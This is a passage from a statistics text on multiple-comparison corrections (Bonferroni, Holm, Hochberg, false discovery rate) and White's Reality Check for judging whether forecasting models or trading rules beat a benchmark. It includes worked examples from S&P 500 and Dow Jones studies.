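Clark and McCracken proved that this works for linear models fitted by least squares, including when many larger models compete with one benchmark. White's theory does not cover cases where the benchmark is a special case of every competitor, because all the differentials then have zero variance. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, their bootstrap had better size and power than methods designed for non-nested models. A researcher could retrain a network in step 4, but their proof would not apply.

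Before testing, a researcher may not know whether two models coincide. They can do so without being nested, if each has its own extra inputs and none of those inputs matter. Economists call such models overlapping. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this by adding artificial noise to the Diebold-Mariano statistic:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t d_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t z_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t^2}}.$$

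The $z_t$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the models differ, $\hat\omega$ stays well above zero and the noise has almost no effect. If the models coincide, the loss differentials vanish faster than the noise, so the noise determines the result. The statistic is approximately standard normal in both cases, so the researcher can use the usual critical values without first testing whether the models overlap. The method also extends to many models.

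In simulations, the test rejected true null hypotheses at close to the intended rate, while the ordinary statistic rejected too rarely for overlapping models and too often for non-nested ones. However, two researchers with the same data and different random numbers can get different p-values. The recommended way of choosing $\eta$ also uses the second derivatives of the training loss, which are hard to use for a large network because the loss is flat in many directions of the weights.

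Other papers change the statistic without adding noise. Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, redefined the loss differential so that its variance does not fall to zero when the models coincide. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) solves the same problem for forecasts several steps ahead, using a test of whether the small model's forecasts encompass the large model's.

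## Bonferroni-type corrections for a family of models

The tests described so far give the right error rate for one model chosen in advance, but forecasters usually try many. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless models at the 5% level and the results are independent. The chance that at least one test rejects is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$, and half the time the smallest p-value is below 0.034. With 100 useless models, the chance of at least one rejection is 99.4%, and half the time the smallest p-value is below 0.007.

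Statisticians call the set of tests a family, and the probability of at least one false rejection in it is the family-wise error rate. The simplest ways to control this rate need only each model's p-value.

### The Bonferroni bound

Under the Bonferroni correction for $m$ models at significance level $\alpha$, the researcher rejects a model's null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. For 20 models at the 5% level, this threshold is 0.0025. Multiplying each p-value by $m$ and comparing the result with $\alpha$ is equivalent.

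Let $U$ be the set of useless models, meaning those whose null hypothesis is true, and let $m_0$ be their number. Then

$$P\big(p_i \le \alpha/m \text{ for some } i \in U\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in U} P(p_i \le \alpha/m) \;\le\; m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The first step uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The bound holds however the events are related, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence between the models. The second step requires only that each p-value is valid, meaning that a useless model gets a p-value of $u$ or less with probability at most $u$.

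The proof also works for any mixture of useless and useful models. Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, calls this strong control of the family-wise error rate. Weak control covers only the case where every null hypothesis is true, so a researcher who wants to say which models beat the benchmark needs strong control.

When the tests are independent, the bound is nearly exact. For 20 independent useless models, the true family-wise error rate is 4.9%.

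A Bonferroni correction requires p-values that are accurate when they are very small, which is harder to achieve than accuracy near 0.05. For example, if a test uses 20 evaluation periods, the correct reference may be a t distribution, but a researcher might use the normal distribution instead. For a statistic of 1.645, the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.050 instead of 0.058, a minor error. For a statistic of 3.29, it gives 0.0005 instead of about 0.0019, so the test rejects a true null nearly four times too often at the level that Bonferroni requires for 100 models.

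### Holm's and Hochberg's procedures

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that Bonferroni's threshold is stricter than necessary once some hypotheses have been rejected. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $\alpha/m$, $\alpha/(m-1)$, $\alpha/(m-2)$ and so on up to $\alpha$. It rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then retains all the remaining ones.

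The proof starts with the Bonferroni argument, which gives at least a $1-\alpha$ chance that every useless model has a p-value above $\alpha/m_0$. Suppose this happens, and consider the first useless model that the procedure reaches. Only the $m - m_0$ useful models can come before it, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. Its p-value is above that, so the procedure stops there without a false rejection. Like Bonferroni's, this argument allows any dependence among the p-values.

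Holm's procedure rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding which hypotheses to reject. In Holm's example with ten independent tests, four null hypotheses are true, four are wildly false and two are moderately false. The probability of rejecting both moderately false hypotheses is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure. The gain is small when few models are useful, as is likely with financial returns.

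Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If the largest is at most $\alpha$, it rejects every hypothesis. Otherwise it retains that hypothesis and compares the next largest p-value with $\alpha/2$, then the next with $\alpha/3$, and so on. Once a p-value meets its threshold, the procedure rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose five networks have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045, and $\alpha$ is 0.05:

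| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm and Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | keep | reject | reject |
| 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | keep | keep | reject |
| 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | keep | keep | reject |
| 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | keep | keep | reject |

Bonferroni rejects one hypothesis, Holm two and Hochberg all five. Holm's procedure stops at the p-value of 0.020, while Hochberg's starts at the largest p-value, 0.045, and rejects all five hypotheses at once. Hochberg's result is fragile here, because the procedure would reject only two hypotheses if the largest p-value were 0.051.

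Hochberg's procedure relies on a test by R. J. Simes of the hypothesis that every model in a group is useless. Simes's test rejects this hypothesis if, for at least one $j$, the $j$-th smallest of the group's $k$ p-values is at most $j\alpha/k$. When $j = k$, the threshold is $\alpha$, so the test rejects whenever the group's largest p-value is at most $\alpha$. If all five models have p-values below $\alpha = 0.05$, the test therefore rejects for every possible group of them, and we can conclude at the 5% level that each of the five is useful.

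This reasoning needs Simes's test to have the right size, which Simes proved only for independent p-values. *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (Sarkar, 2008) shows that the test also has the right size under a form of positive dependence, which includes normally distributed test statistics whose correlations are all zero or positive. Under some other forms of dependence, Hochberg's procedure applied to two useless models makes a false rejection 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

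Forecasting models can violate the condition. With a benchmark of zero and small forecasts, the loss differential is close to $2 f_t y_t$, so the correlation between two models' differentials is roughly the correlation between their forecasts. If one network forecasts that trends will continue and another forecasts that they will reverse, their loss differentials will be negatively correlated. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, proved that under several kinds of negative dependence, the error rate of Simes's test is at most a small constant times its target, however many tests there are. The same bound applies to Hochberg's procedure, because it makes a false rejection only when Simes's test would. Holm's procedure is safer when the researcher knows little about how the forecasts are related.

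### The false discovery rate

One false rejection counts the same toward the family-wise error rate as fifty. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposes controlling the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections, with the proportion set to zero when nothing is rejected. The procedure finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $i\alpha/m$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. With 100 models and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold for the tenth smallest p-value is 0.005, so if that p-value is 0.004, the procedure rejects at least ten hypotheses, whereas Bonferroni rejects only those with p-values of at most 0.0005.

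If all the models are useless, every rejection is false, so the proportion of rejections that are false is 1 whenever the procedure rejects anything. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate. If some models are useful, the false discovery rate is lower, and a procedure that controls only that rate can reject more null hypotheses.

Family-wise control suits testing whether a particular model, usually the best one, really beats the benchmark. False discovery control is better for drawing up a shortlist, for example of forecasts to average together, when a few useless entries are tolerable. It gives no 5% guarantee for any single model, including the one at the top of the list. White considered controlling an average error rate like this but chose the stricter standard because the aim was to select and use the apparently best model. Corradi and Swanson (2005), in *Predictive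 Density Evaluation*, recommend combining the two approaches by first testing whether any model beats the benchmark and, if so, using a multiple-comparison method to find out which ones do.

Like Hochberg's procedure, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs conditions on dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that it controls the false discovery rate when the statistics are positively dependent. Under arbitrary dependence, the rate can be higher than intended by a factor of about the logarithm of the number of tests. Dividing the thresholds by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is 5.2 for 100 tests, prevents this, but Chi and colleagues note that researchers rarely do so because it reduces power so much.

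Adding bad models to a family can also make the false discovery procedure less strict for the others. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of share-price volatility, ran 792 two-sided tests as one family. A two-sided test also rejects when a model is significantly worse, and one model was so bad that many of its 66 tests had tiny p-values. The study warns that these rejections can loosen the threshold for the other models. If all 66 p-values were near zero, the threshold for the next smallest would be $67 \times 0.05/792 = 0.0042$. Without the bad model, the threshold for the smallest of the remaining 726 would be $0.05/726 = 0.00007$.

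Holm's procedure avoids this problem. After 66 rejections, its next threshold is $0.05/(792-66)$, the same as it would have been without the bad model. One-sided tests also prevent the problem, because a model that does worse than the benchmark gets a p-value near 1.

### Models that make nearly the same forecasts

Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the models resemble one another. Suppose a researcher trains 100 copies of a network and they all make identical forecasts. This is effectively one test, so the right threshold is 0.05. Bonferroni uses 0.0005 because the sum in its proof counts the same event 100 times.

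Bonferroni is almost as conservative for near-copies as for identical models. Suppose 100 useless models have normally distributed test statistics and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. At a nominal 5% level, Bonferroni's true family-wise error rate is about 0.5%. A per-model p-value threshold of about 0.009, which Bonferroni would use for five or six models, would bring the rate to 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, Bonferroni's true rate is about 2.5%.

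If every pair of test statistics has the same positive correlation, Bonferroni's family-wise error rate falls to zero as the number of models grows. Dey (2022), in *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures*, proved that the same happens to Holm's procedure, and to any procedure that works down from the smallest p-value and controls the family-wise error rate. The result also holds for unequal correlations, as long as they stay above some positive number. Changing the sequence of thresholds therefore does not solve the problem if the researcher ignores how the models are related.

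White's search covered 3,654 models, each combining a constant with three of the same 29 indicators, so every model shared two of its indicators with 78 others. Multiplying the best model's p-value of 0.107 by 3,654 gives far more than 1, so the Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 1. White's method resamples all the models together, which accounts for their dependence, and gives 0.367. Correcting for about four independent tests would have raised 0.107 to about the same value as White's method.

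### The price in resamples and in data

Because a bootstrap p-value from $B$ resamples is never below $1/(B+1)$, Bonferroni can reject something only if

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad B \ge \frac{m}{\alpha} - 1.$$

At the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction requires at least 1,999 resamples for 100 models and 73,079 for 3,654 models. With fewer, the test cannot reject the null hypothesis, however good a model is. White's 500 resamples were enough for a method that resamples all the models together, but they would allow a Bonferroni correction for at most 25 models.

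The minimum number of resamples is also too low in practice, because a single resample at least as good as the real result then prevents a rejection. For example, a model whose p-value would be 0.0002 with unlimited resamples is well below the threshold for 100 models, but with 1,999 resamples it passes only about two-thirds of the time.

More resamples add little computing time when the forecasts are fixed. Applying 73,079 resamples to White's 3,654 models over 758 days takes about 200 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in minutes. But retraining 100 networks on 1,999 artificial series takes about 139 days on one machine if each network takes a minute to train. The researcher can save most of this time by dropping a network as soon as one artificial score is at least as good as the real one, because the Bonferroni correction then rules out rejecting its null hypothesis. A network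 with no predictive ability then needs about eight retrainings on average, so 100 such networks take about 14 hours.

The simpler ratio $b/B$ only appears to remove the limit, because it can be exactly zero, which passes any threshold. With 100 independent useless models and 999 resamples, the family-wise error rate is 9.5%. Phipson and Smyth explain that in large families, the relative error of a small p-value matters more than its absolute error. In their example of 50,000 tests, understating every p-value by only 1/50,000 makes at least one false rejection highly likely.

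Stricter thresholds also require more data. The table gives the number of daily observations a one-sided test needs for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, using the perfect forecaster from the earlier power calculation, with 0.5% of the variance predictable.

| Models tried | Threshold for each p-value | Test statistic needed | Observations needed | Years of trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
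| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 4,950 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.58 | 9,300 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 13,700 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 17,900 | 71 |
| 3,654 | 0.000014 | 4.19 | 20,300 | 81 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds about 4,300 observations, or 17 years, to the data needed. Going from one model to ten nearly doubles the data needed, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a third. Over the 966 trading days that Sitaula and Opitz used, the perfect forecaster would pass an uncorrected 5% test about 29% of the time and a Bonferroni-corrected test for 100 models about 1.4% of the time.

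### What belongs in a family

All of these corrections require the researcher to count the tests, and the count can determine whether a result is significant. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an economics experiment on how people make rules for others, reports a test with a raw p-value of 0.009. It also reports that Holm's correction raises this p-value to 0.017 in a family of two related tests and to 0.077 in a family of all ten tests.

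*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, usefully defines a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". The study leaves its primary comparison uncorrected because the researchers had fixed it in advance. The same rule applies to neural-network forecasters.

The family includes every architecture the researcher scored on the evaluation data, even those the final paper omits, but not those dropped using only the training data. Kuan and Liu used only the training data to cut their thirty architectures to three, so the Bonferroni factor for that choice is three for each currency.

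If the researcher reports the best run from several sets of random starting weights, or seeds, each seed counts as a test in the family. The best of the 50 Bitcoin runs had a p-value of 0.014 against a fair coin, and the Bonferroni correction for 50 tests raises it to 0.7. If the researcher instead averages the forecasts of all 50 runs and tests the average, this adds only one test to the family.

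The same rule applies to horizons and metrics. A researcher who would report success at one day, five days or twenty days, on either squared or absolute loss, has six chances of a discovery for each network. *Information Flow and Market Risk* counts 660 tests from ten model comparisons, 33 combinations of stock and horizon, and two losses, plus 132 tests comparing nested models. It also reports a joint correction over 1,584 tests, which includes a repeat of the whole exercise with a second way of choosing the training data. Results on two metrics are usually highly correlated, so counting both reduces power, and choosing one in advance is better.

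Assets are the hardest case because the right correction depends on the question. To test whether a network works across a group of currencies, the researcher can average its loss differentials over the currencies each day and run one test. If the researcher is searching for predictable currencies, each one is a possible discovery, so correcting only for the networks tried on each currency is too lenient. With five unpredictable, independent currencies and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false claim is 23%. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) recommends combining the p-values within each family into one p-value for the hypothesis that the family contains no real effect, and then correcting across the families.

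Researchers disagree on whether to correct for multiple comparisons. *Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha* (2025) applied Holm's correction to Diebold-Mariano tests between pairs of models. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), which forecasts electricity prices, dropped five models to compare only well-performing ones and explicitly chose not to correct its pairwise tests. The number of tests grows quickly when every pair is compared. Ten equally accurate models make 45 pairs, and uncorrected tests at the 5% level would on average produce two or three significant differences by chance.

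*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a claim about one hypothesis needs no correction, because its test has a 5% error rate however many others the researcher runs. The family-wise error rate concerns a joint claim about the whole family. This argument is reasonable when the researcher reports every result and draws a separate conclusion from each, such as whether a given network beats the benchmark for the yen. It does not justify testing 20 networks and announcing that the best one beats the benchmark, because the researcher has used the data to choose which hypothesis to make a claim about. If all 20 networks are useless and their tests are independent, the researcher will falsely announce a winner 64% of the time.

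*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) points out that researchers may avoid reporting non-significant comparisons because the remaining ones then need a milder correction. If a researcher tries 100 networks but reports only five, the best appears to need a p-value of 0.01 when it should need 0.0005, and readers cannot detect this from the published p-values.

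## White's Reality Check

White's Reality Check accounts for how the models are related, which a Bonferroni correction does not. It resamples their loss differentials together to estimate how good the best model tends to look by chance.

### The best model's score

Suppose a researcher scores $m$ models against a benchmark over the same $n$ evaluation periods. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average loss differential of model $k$, and let $\mu_k$ be its expected loss differential, or true advantage. The null hypothesis is that the best of the models is no better than the benchmark:

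$$\max_k \mu_k \le 0.$$

The statistic is the largest scaled average:

$$V = \max_k \sqrt n\,\bar d_k.$$

With a single model, the normal distribution gives a good approximation to how much $\sqrt n\,\bar d$ varies by chance. No usable formula exists for the largest of many correlated averages, so White suggested two ways to simulate it. One is to estimate the variances and covariances of all the models' differentials, draw random numbers that follow the same pattern, and record the largest. With 3,654 models, this means estimating about 6.7 million variances and covariances. The other is the bootstrap, which White used. Each resample $i$ gives

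$$V^*_i = \max_k \sqrt n\,\big(\bar d^*_{k,i} - \bar d_k\big),$$

where the resampled averages come from the stationary bootstrap and the subtraction recentres each model on its own average. If $b$ of the $B$ values of $V^*_i$ are at least as large as $V$, the p-value is $(1+b)/(B+1)$, as for a single model.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that at least one model beats the benchmark. The natural candidate is the model with the highest average performance. White proved that if one model is truly better than all the others, the chance that it has the highest average approaches 1 as the evaluation period grows. In a short period, a worse model can still have a higher average by luck.

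### The same days for every model

Suppose the researcher from the eight-day example tries a second model:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.15 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The scaled averages are 0.424 and 0.566, so $V = 0.566$. The earlier resample consisted of days 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 1. On those days, model 2's differentials are −0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Its recentred value is $\sqrt 8 \times (0.25 - 0.20) = 0.141$. Model 1's value was −0.035, so the resample's maximum is 0.141. This is below $V$, so the resample does not add to the p-value.

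Both models have to use the same redrawn days because their differentials on any one day depend on the same outcome. Drawing whole columns of the table keeps that relationship, whereas drawing days separately for each model would make the resampled maximum behave as if the models were independent.

Using the same redrawn days for every model matters most when the models resemble one another. Suppose each of the 100 networks with identical forecasts in the earlier example has a p-value of 0.05 on its own. If they share the redrawn days, all 100 have the same resampled average, so the maximum equals that average and the p-value stays at 0.05. If each network had its own days, the resampled maximum would be the largest of 100 independent draws, and the p-value would be about 0.994. With shared days, adding an exact copy of a model changes neither $V$ nor any $V^*_i$.

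The example is again small enough to calculate exactly when the days are drawn independently. Of the 16.8 million possible resamples, 1,000,435 give model 2 a recentred value of at least 0.566, and 122,010 do so for model 1. No resample does both, so the p-value is 6.0% plus 0.7%, or 6.7%. A Bonferroni correction would double the smaller of the two individual p-values, model 1's 3.8%, and give 7.5%.

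Adding model 2 to the search raised the researcher's best average from 0.15 to 0.20, but it also raised the p-value from 3.8% to 6.7%. Model 2 is noisier and has a p-value of 6.0% on its own. $V$ compares averages without dividing them by their standard errors, so noisy models can dominate both the observed maximum and the resampled ones. White mentioned rescaling as a possible improvement but left it to later research.

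### Why the test assumes exact ties

The null hypothesis covers many cases. All the models might match the benchmark, or one might match it while the other 99 perform much worse. The chance of a large $V$ differs between these cases, so computing a p-value requires choosing one. White chose the case in which every model matches the benchmark, so every $\mu_k$ is zero. Statisticians call this the least favourable case because it makes a false rejection most likely.

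To see why, split each model's scaled average into luck and true advantage:

$$\sqrt n\,\bar d_k = \sqrt n\,(\bar d_k - \mu_k) + \sqrt n\,\mu_k \;\le\; \sqrt n\,(\bar d_k - \mu_k).$$

The inequality holds because $\mu_k$ is zero or negative under the null hypothesis. $V$ is therefore never larger than the maximum of the luck terms, which is the value $V$ would take if every model tied with the benchmark. If that maximum exceeds some threshold 5% of the time, $V$ exceeds it at most 5% of the time, no matter which models do worse than the benchmark or by how much.

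The recentred resamples estimate the distribution of the luck terms whether or not the null hypothesis is true, because the distribution of $\bar d^*_k - \bar d_k$ approximates that of $\bar d_k - \mu_k$ for any value of $\mu_k$.

The Reality Check loses power when some models are much worse than the benchmark, a problem that Hansen's test reduces. In simulations that White ran with Ryan Sullivan, the Reality Check usually rejected true null hypotheses less often than intended.

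### Adding models one at a time

The maximum over $k$ models is the larger of the new model's value and the maximum over the first $k-1$. White used this to build the test into the search itself:

1. Before the search, draw $B$ sets of $n$ days and keep them throughout.
2. For the first model, compute $V_1 = \sqrt n\,\bar d_1$ and, for each set of days, $V^*_{1,i} = \sqrt n\,(\bar d^*_{1,i} - \bar d_1)$.
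3. For each later model $k$, update the observed maximum and all $B$ resampled maxima:

$$V_k = \max\big\{V_{k-1},\ \sqrt n\,\bar d_k\big\}, \qquad V^*_{k,i} = \max\big\{V^*_{k-1,i},\ \sqrt n\,(\bar d^*_{k,i} - \bar d_k)\big\}.$$

4. When the search ends, compare $V_k$ with the $B$ values of $V^*_{k,i}$.

In the example, $V$ goes from 0.424 to 0.566, and the resampled maximum goes from −0.035 to 0.141.

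With 500 resamples, a researcher needs to carry only 501 numbers from one model to the next, however long the search. White pointed out that another researcher could continue the search years later without knowing which models the first had tried. The second researcher would need the 501 numbers, the data, the benchmark's estimation method and the random seed that regenerates the resampled days. Both researchers must include their unsuccessful models, since a model left out of the recursion has no effect on the resampled maxima.

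The p-value after each model is valid if the search was always going to end at that model. A researcher who checks it after every model and stops at the first value below 0.05 will make false discoveries too often, about 23% of the time with 100 independent useless models. The researcher should fix the list of models in advance, or at least not use the running p-value to decide when to stop.

### White's search for S&P 500 forecasters

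White's data ran from March 1988 to May 1994. The first forecasts used 803 days of data, and White evaluated the models on the remaining 758 days, starting in June 1991. The 29 candidate predictors were indicators of the sort commodity traders compute from past prices: the previous day's return, price changes over two to eleven days, the slopes of recent trends, the share of recent days on which the price rose, and differences between short and long moving averages. Each of the 3,654 models used three of these predictors. White drew 500 bootstrap resamples.

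| Measure | Best model | Benchmark | Naive p-value | Bonferroni | Reality Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.6373% | 0.6410% | 0.1068 | 1 | 0.3674 |
| Direction correct | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 1 | 0.2040 |

The model with the lowest squared error used the five-day price change, the ten-day trend and a difference between moving averages. The model that best predicted direction used the ten-day and fifteen-day trends and a different moving-average difference. It predicted the direction correctly on 415 of the 758 days, compared with 385 for the benchmark, which used the average past return.

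The direction result shows the effect of searching most clearly. A researcher who reported only the winning model would have a p-value of 0.0036. That figure is rough, because it corresponds to only about two of the 500 resamples, but any value close to it would be strong evidence of skill for a model chosen in advance. If no model beat the benchmark, the best model in the search would still do at least this well about one time in five.

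Multiplying 0.0036 by 3,654 gives about 13, so the Bonferroni-corrected p-value is capped at 1. The result would have stayed significant at the 5% level after this correction only if White had tried 13 models or fewer. The Reality Check p-value is lower, at 0.2040, because the models overlap. When one model does well by chance, many others do too, and the Reality Check counts a resample only once even if hundreds of models do well in it.

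No single "effective number of models" describes the search. The Reality Check raised the p-value for directional accuracy from 0.0036 to 0.2040, about what a correction for 63 independent tests would give, while the increase for squared error matches a correction for about four. One likely reason is that correlated models often do moderately well together but seldom extremely well together, so their overlap shrinks as the best result becomes more extreme.

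The naive p-value is still useful as a quick screen. The Reality Check p-value computed on the same resamples is never smaller, because in each resample the maximum over all the models is at least as large as the winning model's own value. A researcher whose winning model already looks unremarkable on its own can therefore skip the full test.

### A century of trading rules

Technical trading rules use past prices to decide when to buy, sell or stay out of the market. In 1992, the economists William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron reported that each of 26 rules had beaten holding cash on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. They had tried no other rules, but investors had spent decades trying trading rules, remembering those that did well and forgetting the rest. Even a researcher who tests one famous rule is therefore testing a rule selected by a long search.

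Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tried to reconstruct that search. They assembled 7,846 rules of five kinds:

- 497 filter rules, which buy after the price has risen by a set percentage from a low and sell after a similar fall from a high
- 2,049 moving-average rules, which buy when the price or a short average rises above a longer average
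- 1,220 support-and-resistance rules, which buy when the price passes its recent maximum
- 2,040 channel rules, which buy when the price leaves a narrow range
- 2,040 rules that apply moving averages to a running total of trading volume

They included only rules that investors could have known during the period. This excluded neural networks, because profits from a technology nobody had at the time would not show that investors had overlooked anything.

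The differential for each day was the rule's log return minus that of a benchmark that was always out of the market, so a positive value again favours the rule. The rules have no estimated weights, so estimation error is not a problem. Sullivan and colleagues used 500 resamples, so a p-value of "less than 0.002" means no resample matched the real result.

| Data | Rules searched | Best rule's return per year | Naive p-value | Reality Check p-value |
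|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 26 | 10.1% | < 0.002 | < 0.002 |
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 7,846 | 18.7% | < 0.002 | < 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 26 | 8.6% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 7,846 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 26 | 4.3% | 0.204 | 0.421 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

In the original 90 years of data, the best rule remained significant by a wide margin after the correction. A Bonferroni correction could not have detected this, because with 7,846 rules it needs at least 156,919 resamples to reject any null hypothesis at the 5% level.

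In the ten years after the original sample, the best of the 7,846 rules earned 14.4% a year and had a naive p-value of 0.004, but its Reality Check p-value was 0.341. That rule made only six trades in the decade and held each position for over 400 days on average. The gap between the two p-values was larger for the Sharpe ratio, which divides a rule's average return above the interest rate by its standard deviation. By that measure, the best rule in the S&P 500 futures data had a naive p-value below 0.002 and a Reality Check p-value of 0.987.

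A failure to reject after searching 7,846 rules over ten years could reflect low power. But Sullivan and colleagues also tested one rule chosen in advance, and that test needs no correction. The rule, which was the best up to 1986, bought when the Dow was above its five-day moving average and sold when it was below. From 1987 to 1996 it earned 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.322. Those figures imply a standard error of about six percentage points, so the drop from 18.7% is more than two and a half standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

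Part of the earlier success may never have been available to traders. The best rule over the full century traded 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have eliminated its profit. Sullivan and colleagues also tried acting on each signal one day late, in case some of the closing prices in the index were out of date. The best rule's return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%, which was still significant after the correction, but the best Sharpe ratio was not ($p = 0.26$). Bajgrowicz and Scaillet (2007) re-examined the same 7,846 rules in *Technical Trading Revisited* and concluded that investors could not have picked the successful ones in advance, and that trading costs eliminated the gains entirely.

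Sullivan and colleagues suggested that markets may have become more efficient as computing and trading became cheaper. They also considered whether the 1987 crash made the later period unrepresentative, but leaving out 1987 did not change the result. The Reality Check cannot distinguish between explanations like these. It tests only whether luck in searching the tested rules could explain the best rule's performance, so a rule can pass because of stale prices or because the test omits trading costs.

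The Reality Check can also fail to reject over a long history. *Bootstrap Reality Check & Technical Trading Rules* (Donoho, 2020) reproduces results from a companion study of 9,452 calendar rules, such as staying out of the market in certain months. From 1897 to 1996, the best rule was to hold the Dow every day except Monday. It earned 8.7% a year, compared with 4.6% for the benchmark. Its naive p-value was below 0.002, but its Reality Check p-value was 0.243.

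### Does a longer search bury a real discovery?

White argued that a model with real skill need not become insignificant as others test more models, even if each extra model raises the threshold for significance. For a fixed number of models, if one of them truly beats the benchmark, $V$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ while the resampled maxima converge to a stable distribution, so the p-value goes to zero as data accumulate.

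In the S&P 500 search, the running p-value dropped each time a new best model appeared and crept upwards in between. The rise slowed as the search went on, and at times stopped, because most new models were so similar to earlier ones. In the trading-rule study, the Dow data for 1915 to 1938 show a similar pattern. The p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097 over the first 500 rules, fell below 0.002 when a much better rule appeared, and then barely moved over the remaining 7,000 or so. For the S&P 500 futures, where no rule stood out for long, the p-value climbed to about 0.9.

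White's stronger claim is that the p-value of a truly better model can still go to zero when the number of models grows with the data. A calculation with independent models makes this plausible. Suppose the perfect forecaster from the earlier power calculation, with 0.5% of the variance predictable, is tested alongside useless, independent and equally noisy rivals. With 5,000 days of data, it has an even chance of passing a 5% test in a family of about 8 models. With 10,000 days the family can contain about 250 models, and with 20,000 days about 170,000. The threshold for the best of $m$ independent models rises only as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, so the number of models has to grow exponentially with the data to keep the test from detecting a truly better one.

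The test can still detect a real advantage as models are added, provided the researcher limits the complexity of the collection. One measure of complexity White mentions is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that a collection of yes-or-no forecasters can label in every possible way. If the collection is simple enough by such a measure, the largest luck term stays bounded however many models the collection contains, and a real advantage, which grows with $\sqrt n$, eventually exceeds it. White compared this with tests for a change in a relationship at an unknown date. Those tests gain power as the series gets longer, even though there are more candidate dates to search, because neighbouring dates give nearly the same result.

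Without this limit, a collection of forecasters can make any test unable to detect skill. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of "up" and "down" calls, so a researcher who includes all of them is certain to have one forecaster with a perfect record, as in the newsletter scam. The same is true over 758 days with $2^{758}$ sequences. The luck term then grows as fast as a real advantage would, so the test can never distinguish skill from luck. A list of 100 networks trained only on earlier data is far from this extreme, but a search that keeps adjusting networks in response to their evaluation scores moves towards it, because the relevant collection includes every network the search could have reached.

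White offered this argument as a heuristic and left the proof to others. Later theory covers searches that grow with the data, mostly for independent observations. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) shows that a bootstrap can approximate the distribution of the largest of $p$ averages even when $p$ is much larger than the number of observations $n$, however the averages are correlated. *Beyond Gaussian Approximation* (2017) proves that the ordinary bootstrap works when $n$ is much larger than $(\ln p)^5$. For White's 3,654 models, $(\ln p)^5$ is about 37,000, and he had 758 evaluation days. The condition limits how fast the search may grow as the data accumulate, so this gap does not show that White's p-values were wrong, but the theorem gives no assurance about them at this sample size.

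## Hansen's test, stepwise tests and model confidence sets

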